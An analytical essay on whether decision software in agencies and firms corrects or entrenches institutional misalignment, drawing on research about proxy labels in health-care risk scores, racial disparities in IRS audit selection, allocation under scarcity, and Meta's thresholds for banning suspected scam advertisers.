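# Does AI Judgment in Bureaucracies Correct or Entrench Misaligned Incentives?

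## How organisations drift from their purpose, and where decision systems enter

Institutional misalignment is a lasting gap between an organisation's stated purpose and what its budgets, targets and rewards lead it to do. A benefits agency exists to pay eligible people the right amount, but its ministry may judge it by how much it saves. A health insurer promises to pay for the care its members need, but earns more in years when it pays for less. Such gaps existed long before computers, but since the 1960s agencies and firms have passed a growing share of their decisions about people to decision systems, meaning any software that makes such decisions or advises on them.

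Such software can correct the drift by moving decisions closer to the stated purpose. It can also entrench it by making decisions that serve the wrong aim more frequent, more uniform or harder to reverse, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did when it automated the pursuit of supposed welfare debts. Serious evidence supports both possibilities. Much of the disagreement comes from people looking at different parts of the decision or comparing the software with different alternatives.

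### Habit and reward

An organisation can lose its purpose without anybody wanting it to. Merton (1957), in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, called this process goal displacement. An office that handles many cases needs reliable staff, so it trains people to follow rules and promotes those who do. Over their careers, officials come to value the rules for their own sake, until "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". They then apply a rule even to a case that nobody foresaw when the rule was written, so the discipline that usually makes the office efficient causes it to fail.

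Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. American law required five years' continuous residence before naturalisation, and Balchen had spent part of his five years in Antarctica, on an expedition that sailed under the American flag. The naturalisation bureau held that he had left the country. Treating the expedition's base as American soil would have meant taking a position on an international question, which the bureau had no authority to do. Nobody in the bureau gained from this ruling. Merton traces such rigidity to seniority pay, pensions and planned careers, which reward conformity. He adds that the clients of a public agency usually can't take their business elsewhere, so their protests have little effect.

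Economists instead explain drift by what people are paid to do. They start from the principal-agent problem, which arises when someone who acts for others has different interests and knows more than they do. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) adds that most jobs contain several tasks, some of which an employer can measure far better than others. In the model, the employer pays a wage *w* = *β* + *α·x*, where *β* is a fixed sum, *x* is the list of things the employer can measure and *α* is the rate paid for each. The employee divides effort *t* among the tasks to maximise *α·μ(t)* − *C(t)*, the expected performance pay minus the personal cost of the effort. Effort on a task that does not affect *x* adds to that personal cost but earns no performance pay. If the cost depends only on total effort, raising the rate for one measured task draws effort away from the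 others.

Suppose a benefits office pays its officers €2 for every file they close. An officer has eight hours and 24 files, six of which lack a document. A complete file takes 20 minutes. The officer can refuse an incomplete claim, which also takes 20 minutes, or telephone the applicant and get the missing document, which takes an hour. Refusing all six earns the officer €48. Telephoning all six leaves time for only six other files and earns €24. No manager has ordered anyone to refuse eligible people, but a wrong refusal earns the same €2 as a right one. On a flat wage, the officer would lose no money by telephoning. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that where important work is hard to measure, the best incentive on the measurable work may be none at all. One of their examples is teachers' pay. Critics of bonuses for test scores feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and writing for whatever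 the test covered, and the model supports their concern.

A person on a flat wage may still do some of the unmeasured work, out of training or decency. Software that a developer has tuned to predict one number will leave out anything the number doesn't capture. But Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer does best to put the easily measured tasks in one job and the hard-to-measure ones in another. An agency could follow that advice by giving the countable work to software and leaving the cases that need a telephone call to staff on flat pay. The theory alone therefore doesn't establish whether software would correct misaligned incentives or entrench them.

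### Who holds the discretion

Discretion is the freedom an official or employee has to choose how a rule applies to a particular case. In 1980 the political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for welfare workers, police officers and others who deal directly with citizens and have considerable discretion. He argued that their routines and shortcuts effectively become the public policy they carry out. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) examines what happened when computers arrived, and its account of Dutch student grants shows the good and bad sides of discretion before then. The grant officers knew many of their students and sometimes rang them to ask how they were doing. They also gave girls less than boys, on the grounds that girls could sew their own clothes, and one head of department turned down a student he had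 seen arriving by car.

The office installed its first computers in the mid-1960s, to store records and print letters. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s the officer did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. A new law in 1986 specified the assessment in detail, clerks typed in the forms, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected. Later the students entered their own data, and the clerks began to disappear too. In the resulting system-level bureaucracy, it is the designers who shape policy, by deciding what a vague term means and how one database connects to another. Dutch traffic fines changed in the same way. A driver who exceeds the limit by 15 kilometres an hour pays a fixed sum whatever the circumstances, and a prosecutor may no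 longer reduce it even if a road sign was missing.

Automation kept decisions from depending on whether an official saw the applicant arrive by car. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research in comparable agencies that found the legal quality of decisions much higher where expert systems fully supported them. But the designers of the student-grant system had built in their own reading of the travel-expenses rules, which the administrative court rejected. A mistake like this in code affects every applicant to whom the rule applies, not only those whose files one official handles.

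Mistakes of that sort can be hard to remove. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, looked at child benefit, where the computer made 77% of the decisions in 2014, and at income tax, where it settled about 90% of 11 million returns a year. The software had been added to over many years, and even the agencies' own IT experts could not isolate the decision rules from the rest of it. When an agency withdrew a decision, it sometimes could not delete the old entry and could only attach a note that it was wrong, while other agencies drew on the same data. Zouridis and colleagues concluded that these agencies had become faster and more even-handed in most respects, but worse at responding to hard cases.

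Goldsmith and Yang (2026), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, argue that AI redistributes discretion across the levels of an organisation. The Dutch history could be read as showing that automation abolishes it at the front desk. In Valencia, civil servants use a tool called SALER that flags irregularities in public procurement. They may interpret or ignore its alerts, and they tell the IT staff which risk indicators need work. In two Swedish municipalities, caseworkers helped to design and adjust the rules that software uses to prepare decisions on social assistance, so some judgment moved from individual cases to writing rules but stayed within the profession. The shift went the other way in Brazil's environmental police, where commanders can now follow patrols in real time. As the multitask model predicts, officers reported giving priority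 to what the dashboard counts, such as the frequency of patrols, over their own sense of the situation.

Goldsmith and Yang chose these cases to illustrate a conceptual argument, so the cases show that discretion can move in these ways but are little evidence of how often it does. Still, the argument is a reason to look at who holds discretion, as well as how much of it there is. If a caseworker's judgment passes to a manager with a savings target, the organisation has as much discretion as before, but the person who holds it has more reason to use it for the wrong aim.

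### Rules, scores and language models

So far "the software" has covered systems that work in different ways. In a fixed-rule system, programmers write out the conditions, such as paying a set amount if income is below a certain line. A predictive score estimates how likely an outcome is in a new case, using a statistical model that a developer has fitted to past cases. A language model is trained by a developer on a large amount of general text, and an agency adapts it to a task largely by giving it instructions in ordinary language.

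They also fail in different ways, as the examples in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) show. The benefits platforms of Florida, Texas and California run on fixed rules, and their failures typically came from coding errors in those rules. Anyone with access can in principle read such a rule, but may not see its effects from the text. For example, a rule that refuses benefits after six months out of work looks neutral but may exclude women on maternity leave. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a screening tool uses a regression on old child-welfare records to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. Auditors can inspect its weights, but such a model can reproduce any inequalities in its records. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which ran on an outside company's language model, told employers that they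 could take a cut of their workers' tips, which is illegal. The city had not tested the model enough on local law.

Rystrøm and colleagues split these kinds further, into five. They separate scores whose logic experts can inspect from scores whose logic they can't, and language models that only respond from agents that act over many steps. They warn researchers against ignoring these differences. Of the 91 highly cited papers they read on AI in public administration, published between 2019 and 2025, 55% did not make clear what kind of system they had studied, about 31% opened with the dangers of one kind and then examined another, and 41% drew at least one conclusion broader than their evidence allowed. A single overly broad conclusion was enough to count a paper, so the 41% doesn't mean that two-fifths of the findings are wrong. However, the second reader could only remove criticisms, not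 add them, which biases the counts downwards.

Only 11 of the papers clearly studied general-purpose models, and none studied agents, partly because a sample of highly cited papers leaves out recent work. The research on decision systems in bureaucracies is therefore mostly about rules and scores. Some of the findings will apply to language models, but each one needs its own argument for why it does. For instance, a study of how officials respond to a number between 1 and 20 may be a poor guide to how they respond to a page of fluent reasons, particularly since those reasons may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

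### From target to appeal

A decision passes through several stages, and the wrong aim can enter at any of them. In a benefits agency that uses a fraud detector, someone first chooses the target, which is what the system will predict. The agency wants to know which claims are fraudulent, but no database records that directly, so it uses a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as whether investigators recovered money in similar cases. The data come from past investigations, so they depend on where investigators chose to look. A manager sets the threshold, the score at which the agency acts. Staff may then check the flagged claim and override the system's recommendation. Finally, the claimant may appeal. Decisions made by fixed rules go through the same stages, with the target and threshold written into the rules' conditions.

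A false positive is a claim the agency acted against but should have left alone, and a false negative is one it left alone but should have acted on. The system's error profile is the balance between these two kinds of error, and between the groups of people who suffer them. It depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are what the detector looks for. Suppose 200 of 10,000 claims are ineligible, and the detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

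| | Ineligible claims | Eligible claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of the 670 flags, 490 are wrong, or nearly three in four. This is because 5% of the many eligible claimants far outnumber 90% of the few ineligible ones. If 2,000 of the claims were ineligible, the same detector would produce 1,800 correct flags and 400 wrong ones.

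The value of this detector depends on what the agency does with the flagged files. If staff review each one before any payment is stopped, they find 180 ineligible claims in 670 files, compared with about 13 in 670 files picked at random. If a flag stops the payment automatically, 490 eligible people lose their income along with the 180 ineligible claimants. An agency judged on savings has little incentive to distinguish the two cases, because a wrongly stopped payment that nobody contests is recorded as a saving.

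### Compared with what?

Alarming numbers like these need to be compared with how the office decided before. Coglianese and Lai (2022) make that comparison central in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*. They reply to critics who call digital algorithms complex, opaque and prone to bias that the human procedures by which governments already run have the same faults, and that no perfect decision-maker is available. In *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) present evidence that judges' sentences vary with the defendant's race and that the outcomes of American disability claims differ markedly from one official to the next. They also cite an estimate that algorithms could cut the jailing of defendants before trial by up to 42% with no rise in crime. That figure is a projection, and a court that adopted such a tool might see a smaller reduction.

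*Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (The Regulatory Review, 2022), a short version of the argument, qualifies the slogan by asking officials to check that the goal is clear enough to state precisely, that relevant and current data exist, and that the system improves on existing practice.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that bad human decisions don't show that machine decisions are better. They say that machines decide differently and favour whatever an agency can quantify, so automation changes the nature of the decision as well as its accuracy. They add that people often review a machine's output badly, which weakens the hope of getting the best of both. They are right that human failings don't prove machines are better, but Coglianese and Lai don't rely on that inference, since they ask for proof case by case. The remaining disagreement is about what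 to measure when comparing human and machine decisions. If the test measures only what the system predicts, the system has an advantage from the start, and a caseworker's telephone call to a confused applicant counts as wasted time.

A misaligned organisation poses a harder problem for the human-baseline argument. Coglianese and Lai argue that automation may make government more accountable because machine learning requires a mathematically precise objective. They see no risk of corruption in the algorithm itself, provided its operators act responsibly and answer to the public. Those conditions are in doubt in an agency that pursues savings at the expense of correct payments. A precise objective helps if people outside the agency can read it and object, but otherwise it only makes the agency pursue the wrong goal more exactly.

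The alternative to a predictive score is sometimes a list of eligible categories rather than an official's judgment. Johnson and Zhang (2022), in *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?*, point out that American social programmes often decide whom to help by category, with priority groups that people have picked by hand, sometimes through political power. Researchers have rarely studied the drawbacks of such categories, and Johnson and Zhang think predictive scores could in some cases narrow the inequalities the categories leave. A score may therefore improve on these categories even if it is cruder than a thoughtful caseworker's judgment.

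To show that a system has corrected a misaligned organisation, one must compare the organisation with itself before the system was introduced, or with similar offices that lack it, under similar budgets and targets. The comparison must count both false positives and false negatives, and judge them by something other than the system's own proxy. A benefits agency, for example, could freshly review a sample of files, including files the system never flagged. It would be evidence of entrenchment if wrong decisions that serve the agency's private aim increased, the same error spread to every office, or victims waited longer to get a decision reversed. Savings, speed and accuracy on the proxy prove little, because an agency could report improvement on all three while drifting further from its purpose.

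Even good figures may leave the cause of an improvement unclear. When the Dutch student-grant office stopped leaving awards to the judgment of individual officers, it had new software, and from 1986 it also had a new law that spelled out the assessment in detail. We can't tell from the history of that one office how much of the improvement came from the software and how much from the law.

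## What the system is told to predict

Before anyone can set a threshold, a developer has to choose the proxy, also called the label. Suppose a hospital group wants to give extra nursing to the patients who need it most. Nobody has recorded how much nursing each past patient needed, so the developer picks a recorded quantity that tends to rise and fall with need and trains the model to predict it.

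Most organisations keep records for reasons that have nothing to do with prediction. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out that American hospitals collect much of their data to bill insurers. They see predicting a patient's costs instead of the patient's health as a natural result of how institutions produce data, though a researcher might call it naive. Bills cover every patient and are all in dollars, whereas to measure illness a hospital would have to combine diagnoses and laboratory results and agree on how much each should count. Budgets give hospitals another reason to predict costs, because a nursing programme that is partly meant to save money seems to need a forecast of spending.

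Other organisations make similar substitutions. Police forces predict recorded crime, employers predict supervisors' ratings, and child-protection agencies may predict removal into foster care rather than harm to the child. A convenient proxy can be a sign of self-interest, but an honest developer with the same records might well choose it too.

### Accurate about spending, wrong about illness

A score is calibrated if people with the same score have, on average, the outcome it predicts, whichever group they belong to. Let *R* be the score, *C* a patient's spending next year, *H* the number of chronic conditions and *g* the patient's group. A score that is calibrated for spending satisfies

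E[*C* | *R* = *r*, *g*] = *r*

for every score *r* and every group. Now suppose that the health system spends *k*<sub>g</sub> dollars per condition on patients in group *g*, at every score. Average spending at a given score is then *k*<sub>g</sub> times the average number of conditions, and so

E[*H* | *R* = *r*, *g*] = *r* / *k*<sub>g</sub>.

If *k* differs between two groups, one group will be sicker than the other at every score, even though the score predicts spending accurately for both. Say the health system spends $2,000 a year per condition on group A and $1,500 on group B. Patients with a score of $6,000 will have three conditions on average in group A and four in group B. Those patients will cost an average of $6,000 in both groups, so comparing scores with bills will not reveal the difference.

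Even a perfect forecast of spending would leave the same gap. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) adds that when the label is wrong, extra data can make a model worse at predicting true need. Adding distance to the nearest hospital might do this, if people who live nearby spend more without being sicker.

### The health-care algorithm

The best-known example comes from Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They had unusual access to a commercial product's inputs, label and scores, and to what later happened to the patients. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million Americans a year, using the scores to choose patients for programmes with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. At the hospital studied, patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically,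 and doctors considered those above the 55th.

The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm didn't use race, and it forecast spending about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in spending a year. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles, such as transport, time off work, distrust of doctors and the way doctors treat Black patients.

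They then trained three new models on the same data, changing only the label. For each model, they looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all spending in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable spending (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
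| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

A developer could have defended any of these labels, but the choice among them nearly doubled the share of top-scoring patients who were Black. The doctors who saw the scores did little to correct for the original label. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%.

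The study compares one label with another, and it is strong evidence that the algorithm's label kept help from sicker Black patients. It doesn't show whether the software made the hospital's choices less fair, because it doesn't compare the algorithm with how the hospital chose patients before it had one. Doctors working unaided might have done better or worse.

When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. In a test, the researchers and the company replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. At the time of publication, they still only hoped to include the improvement in a later version of the product. In 2020 Congress asked a federal health agency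 to review algorithms that use race and ethnicity, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*. In 2025 Liu and colleagues were still describing widely deployed tools that use predicted cost as a stand-in for health.

### Which tax returns to audit

A second case concerns the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, and the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supplements the income of low- and moderate-income workers. The IRS pays the credit even to people who owe no tax. A claimant may get too much by listing a child who doesn't qualify. Another may hide business income, which lowers the tax due and can also make a well-off person appear eligible for the credit.

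*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024; first circulated in January 2023) examined 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for the 2014 tax year. The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. They found that the agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the earned income tax credit, whose returns were selected by a largely automated process that didn't use race. The IRS also audited Black claimants more often than other claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts.

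To find the cause, Elzayn and colleagues needed data on errors in returns that nobody had suspected. They used the IRS's research audits, which examine a random sample of taxpayers almost line by line. They ranked the credit claimants in this sample in several ways and simulated auditing the top 1.45% of each ranking, about the share that the IRS actually audited.

| Target of the ranking | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
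|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Overclaimed credits, as a model predicts them | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Overclaimed credits, with perfect knowledge | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Total unpaid tax, as a model predicts it | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Total unpaid tax, with perfect knowledge | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Switching from predicting overclaimed credits to predicting total unpaid tax reverses the racial gap. The credit has a maximum, which limits how much a wrongly claimed child can cost the government, but hidden business income can be any size. The claimants who hid the most income were disproportionately non-Black. Black claimants more often made errors about children. The researchers suggest this is partly because the rules stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child, even if they help support that child.

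In the later version of their study, Elzayn and colleagues found that the actual gap depended on whether the target was credits or all unpaid tax. They found no evidence that the choice between finding any sizeable overclaim and finding the most dollars of overclaimed credits drove the gap. Some early accounts described the problem differently, including one from ITEP (2023), a tax-policy think tank, which suggested that the main issue might be whether the IRS looked for the mere existence of underreported income.

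The label explains only part of the gap. With perfect knowledge of overclaimed credits, the gap would have been 1.08 percentage points, but it was 1.96. Poor data may explain some of the difference, since birth records more often lacked the father's details for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

The IRS judged its selection software mainly by a flawed measure, the "no-change rate", which is the share of audits that left a return unchanged. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, explains that if a taxpayer didn't answer an audit letter and the IRS had not yet paid the refund, the IRS kept the money and counted the audit as a change. Between 25% and 36% of audits from its main selection system closed without a reply in the years 2017 to 2022. An eligible person who missed a letter could therefore count as a success for the software,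 and the agency used past results to plan future audits. IRS officials told GAO that earlier research had not found large numbers of eligible people among those who didn't reply, so the effect may be small, but the no-change rate can't be used to measure it.

The IRS had reasons to concentrate on the credit. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income cost it $369.70 on average, compared with $23.09 for any other claimant. According to the Treasury Department's Audit Disparities Subcommittee (2024), reports on improper payments also led Congress and government auditors to press for more audits of these claimants. Elzayn and colleagues note that Congress did not require the agency to prioritize overclaimed credits over other unpaid tax. This fits the definition of institutional misalignment, because the agency exists to collect the tax people owe but had financial and political reasons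 to pursue one part of it. The study doesn't cover the years before the main selection system was introduced in 2001, so it can't show whether software widened the racial gap.

In May 2023 Danny Werfel, then the IRS commissioner, told a senator that the agency was "deeply concerned" by the findings. In September the IRS (2023) reported that its own research had broadly confirmed them and that it had begun to change how it selected cases. It introduced a new scoring model in 2024 and planned trials of two others, one aimed at business expenses. It started 86,521 audits of credit claimants in the 2024 fiscal year, down from 183,607 the year before.

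TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax, found that the IRS had no results from these changes yet and no measurable goal for reducing the gap. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year. The cut in audits spares many people an audit, but it doesn't by itself change who is more likely to face one. If the IRS halved both actual rates in the table, Black claimants would still be nearly three times as likely to be audited.

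### What a new label costs

Relabelling takes little technical work. The health-care manufacturer kept its data, inputs and training process, and changed only the quantity it predicted. Developers do not always need a large study to choose a better label, either. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) returned to the health-spending case and identified the less biased label from a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of those available.

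Agreeing on what the label should stand for takes longer. The health-care company could act quickly because nobody disputed that a programme for patients with complex needs should reach the sickest, and the new index still gave some weight to cost. The IRS told the inspector general that it wanted to select people solely by their risk of noncompliance. That goal doesn't settle whether a parent who wrongly claims a child should rank above a contractor who hides $50,000, and the answer largely determines whom the agency audits.

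Changing the label may also change the work staff must do. Elzayn and colleagues warn that the IRS can't simply swap one model for another. If its model predicted total unpaid tax and it audited as many claimants as before, the share of audited returns with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%, and the audits would cost nearly ten times as much. The extra tax found would exceed the extra cost, but the agency would need more skilled examiners, who take far longer to train than a model takes to refit, and it would probably have to do fewer audits at first.

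### Better ranking or more places

Some critics object that no label can solve a shortage. If a programme has room for 3% of patients, a better ranking changes who gets in but not how many. Liu and colleagues argue that an organisation may sometimes do more good by adding resources than by allocating them more carefully, and that predictive tools can make cost-cutting seem more legitimate. Their example is a questionnaire that many American cities adopted to decide which homeless people should get housing first. It took about an hour and asked about painful parts of a person's life, but it came with no extra resources to support its use at scale. After evaluations found that it missed some people's vulnerability, its maker announced that cities should stop using it.

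Moon and Guha (2026) examine the effect of scarcity mathematically in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*. Under a strict ranking, an agency serves everyone in the top category before it turns to the next. In the category where places run out, each person's chance is the number of places left divided by the number of people in that category, and everyone in lower categories gets nothing. Under weighted shares, each category receives a fixed share of the places, so nobody's chance falls to zero. When places are very scarce, a strict ranking can produce very large relative gaps between groups that are spread unevenly across the categories. If 40% of one group and 1% of another get help, the first group is 40 times as likely to get it. If both rates rise by one percentage point, the ratio drops to about 20, although the gap is still 39 points.

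Moon and Guha's worked example uses shelter records from a large North American city and supposes that 5% of the people in shelters will get housing. If families came before single adults, refugee claimants would have a 26% higher chance of housing than others (5.5% against 4.4%, a gap of about one percentage point). If families received 70% of the places and single adults 30%, the difference would be 13%. The authors chose those weights arbitrarily. A relative gap doesn't prove unfairness, since families may need housing more urgently. Moon and Guha accept that some priority may be necessary. A lottery treats everyone alike but is hard to defend when a few people are in acute need.

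Another problem with ranking people by need is that the neediest person isn't always the one who would benefit most from help. Liu and colleagues distinguish how a person would fare without help, *Y*(0), from the difference that help would make, *Y*(1) − *Y*(0), where *Y*(1) is how the person would fare with it. Most risk scores estimate something close to *Y*(0). An American unemployment programme scored claimants from 1 to 20 by how long they were likely to stay on benefits, and required those with high scores to attend training and job-search services. The forecast was better than earlier ones in other states, but how long a person was likely to be out of work had little to do with how much the services helped. An agency might still put the worst-off first on moral grounds, but it couldn't claim that this would get the most people back to work.

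Predicting risk is enough when the help works for nearly everyone at risk, as an umbrella does for anyone caught in the rain. Liu and colleagues think this may be true of large cash payments to people a model predicts will become homeless, if the payments are effective enough.

Whether to spend money on better ranking or on more places depends on how much applicants differ in what they would gain. Better ranking increases a programme's total benefit by raising the average gain per place, while more capacity increases it by helping more people. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 50 places, and 100 of them would gain ten units each while the rest would gain one. A lottery would yield 95 units on average and a perfect ranking would yield 500. The lottery would need about 263 places to match that. But if every applicant would gain two units, or if no available data could tell the applicants apart,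 the best ranking would do no better than a lottery, and only new places would help. Available data may often be too weak to tell applicants apart, since Liu and colleagues cite several studies in which complex models predicted people's lives little better than simple ones.

In the health-care case, changing the label helped a programme reach sicker patients, but only within its limited number of places. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a programme with room for 1.3% of patients. Selecting patients by predicted illness instead of predicted spending raised the share of all active chronic conditions it covered from 4.7% to 7.6%, with the same number of places. More than 92% of the conditions were still outside the programme, and no ranking could have brought most of them in.

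## Where the threshold is set, and who pays for mistakes: content moderation

Someone still has to decide how high a score must be before the organisation acts on it, however good the label is. The hospital and the IRS had a limited number of places or audits, so they could work down from the top of the ranking until they ran out. But a social media company can remove as many posts and ban as many advertisers as it likes, so its thresholds largely determine how many scams its users see and how many innocent people lose an account.

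### The cost of each mistake

Suppose a classifier gives each advertiser a calibrated probability *p* of being a scammer. Let *C*<sub>FP</sub> be the cost of banning an honest advertiser (a false positive) and *C*<sub>FN</sub> the cost of leaving a scammer in place (a false negative). A ban has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*<sub>FP</sub>, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *pC*<sub>FN</sub>. Banning is therefore cheaper when

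*p* > *C*<sub>FP</sub> / (*C*<sub>FP</sub> + *C*<sub>FN</sub>).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If missing a scammer is nine times as bad as banning an honest advertiser, it is 0.1. By the same formula, an organisation that acts only above 0.95 behaves as if a false positive were 19 times as bad as a false negative.

The formula doesn't settle whose costs to count. An organisation that decides for itself will tend to count its own, and a welfare agency, for example, bears little of the cost of a wrong accusation. For a company that sells advertising, any ban loses the revenue *R* that the advertiser would have brought in. A wrong ban also costs it goodwill, *G*. A scammer who stays does harm *H* to victims, and the company bears a share *s* of that harm, through fines, lawsuits or users who leave. Its expected cost is *R* + (1 − *p*)*G* if it bans and *psH* if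 it doesn't, so it bans when

*p* > (*R* + *G*) / (*sH* + *G*).

If *R* = 20, *G* = 10 and *H* = 100, a company that bears all the harm (*s* = 1) will ban any advertiser whose probability of being a scammer is above 30/110, or 0.27. If it bears a fifth of the harm (*s* = 0.2), the threshold is 30/30, or 1.0, and it gains nothing by banning even an advertiser it knows to be a scammer. If its share is smaller still, the threshold is above 1, which no probability can reach.

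The next table applies these costs to an invented group of 1,000 suspicious advertisers, all with scores of at least 0.30. Of these, 578 are scammers.

| Ban at or above | Scammers banned | Honest advertisers banned | Scammers left | Company's cost if *s* = 1 | Company's cost if *s* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 98 | 2 | 480 | 50,020 | 11,620 |
| 0.60 | 338 | 62 | 240 | 32,620 | 13,420 |
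| 0.30 | 578 | 422 | 0 | 24,220 | 24,220 |

The classifier is the same in every row, but the best threshold for the company is the lowest one when it pays for all the harm and the highest one when it pays for a fifth of it.

The lowest threshold isn't necessarily the best for everyone else. At that threshold, 422 honest advertisers are banned, and *G* covers only what their anger costs the company. If each of them also lost 100 in sales, a regulator counting everyone's losses would put the cost of a false positive at 130 and set the threshold at about 0.57. A high threshold may protect honest traders as well as revenue, and nobody can tell from the threshold alone which the company meant to protect.

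### How Meta treated suspected scammers

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, earns nearly all its revenue from advertising. In November 2025, Reuters described internal Meta documents about scam ads in the first of a series of stories reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems estimated at least a 95% chance that the advertiser was committing fraud. With the invented costs above, a company that bore about 22% of the harm would choose that threshold, but nobody outside Meta knows the real costs.

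When suspected scammers fell below the threshold, Meta charged them more for ads. Advertisers on its platforms compete in auctions, and under a policy of "penalty bids" a suspect had to pay more to win. Beijing Tengze Technology was one of Meta's 200 largest advertisers worldwide. Meta found that more than half of the company's ads broke the rules against deceptive practices, and charged it more instead of banning it. Meta told Reuters that it later cut ties with the company.

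A surcharge can be more profitable for the company than either a ban or doing nothing. Suppose that, in the same example, it halves the number of ads a scammer buys and raises the price of each by half. The company's revenue falls from 20 to 15 and the harm from 100 to 50. If the company bears a fifth of the harm, it gains 5 from the surcharge and nothing from either a ban or doing nothing. If it bears all the harm, the surcharge leaves it 35 worse off than a ban. A surcharge can still reduce harm compared with what the company did before. Meta says that its own surcharge did so, and that tests in the months after it began found fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue.

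According to another document, in the first half of 2025 Meta did not allow the team that vetted questionable advertisers to take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Revenue lost from honest ads that the team blocked by mistake counted toward this cap. Meta was earning $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads that it considered a "higher legal risk", so the team could have given up at most about 4% of that income. A cap like this can override any threshold. It didn't rise if fraud did, and once the team reached it, the team would have had to leave the next scammer alone, however certain it was that the ads were scams.

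Meta's rules also differed by account size. Meta blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" collected more than 500 strikes without being shut down. Large advertisers run more ads, so they will collect more strikes at the same rate of wrongdoing, which could justify part of the difference.

In late 2024 Meta projected that ads for scams, illegal gambling and prohibited products would bring in 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion. The clearest scam ads accounted for about $7 billion a year. Executives planned to reduce the 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027.

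A lower certainty threshold for the classifier wouldn't have caught every scam, because Meta's rules permitted some of them. When the Singapore police gave Meta 146 examples of scams, Meta's staff found that only 23% broke the company's rules. The others included fake concert tickets and discounts that were too good to be true.

### Meta's reply and the question of motive

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said Meta had since found that the true figure was lower, but he wouldn't give it. According to Stone, the estimate was meant to support planned spending on fighting fraud, which Meta then carried out. He said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and that penalty bids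 were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive. He denied that Meta's policy was to act only when forced. He also said that Meta had substantially expanded its anti-scam staff, that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025. In a statement quoted in Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem*, the company said the leak focused on its attempts to measure the problem and left out much of what it had done about it.

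These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because removals can rise when more scams arrive and user reports can fall when people give up on reporting. Meta's safety staff estimated in 2023 that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged users. Platformer compared Meta's removals with Google's 415 million scam ads in 2024, but neither company publishes the figure needed, the share of its ads that are scams.

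The documents show that Meta had these rules and that staff discussed enforcement in terms of revenue. The published extracts include no explanation of why the ban threshold was 95%. Meta may have chosen it because it feared losing revenue, wanted to protect honest businesses or doubted the classifier, so any account of the motive is an inference.

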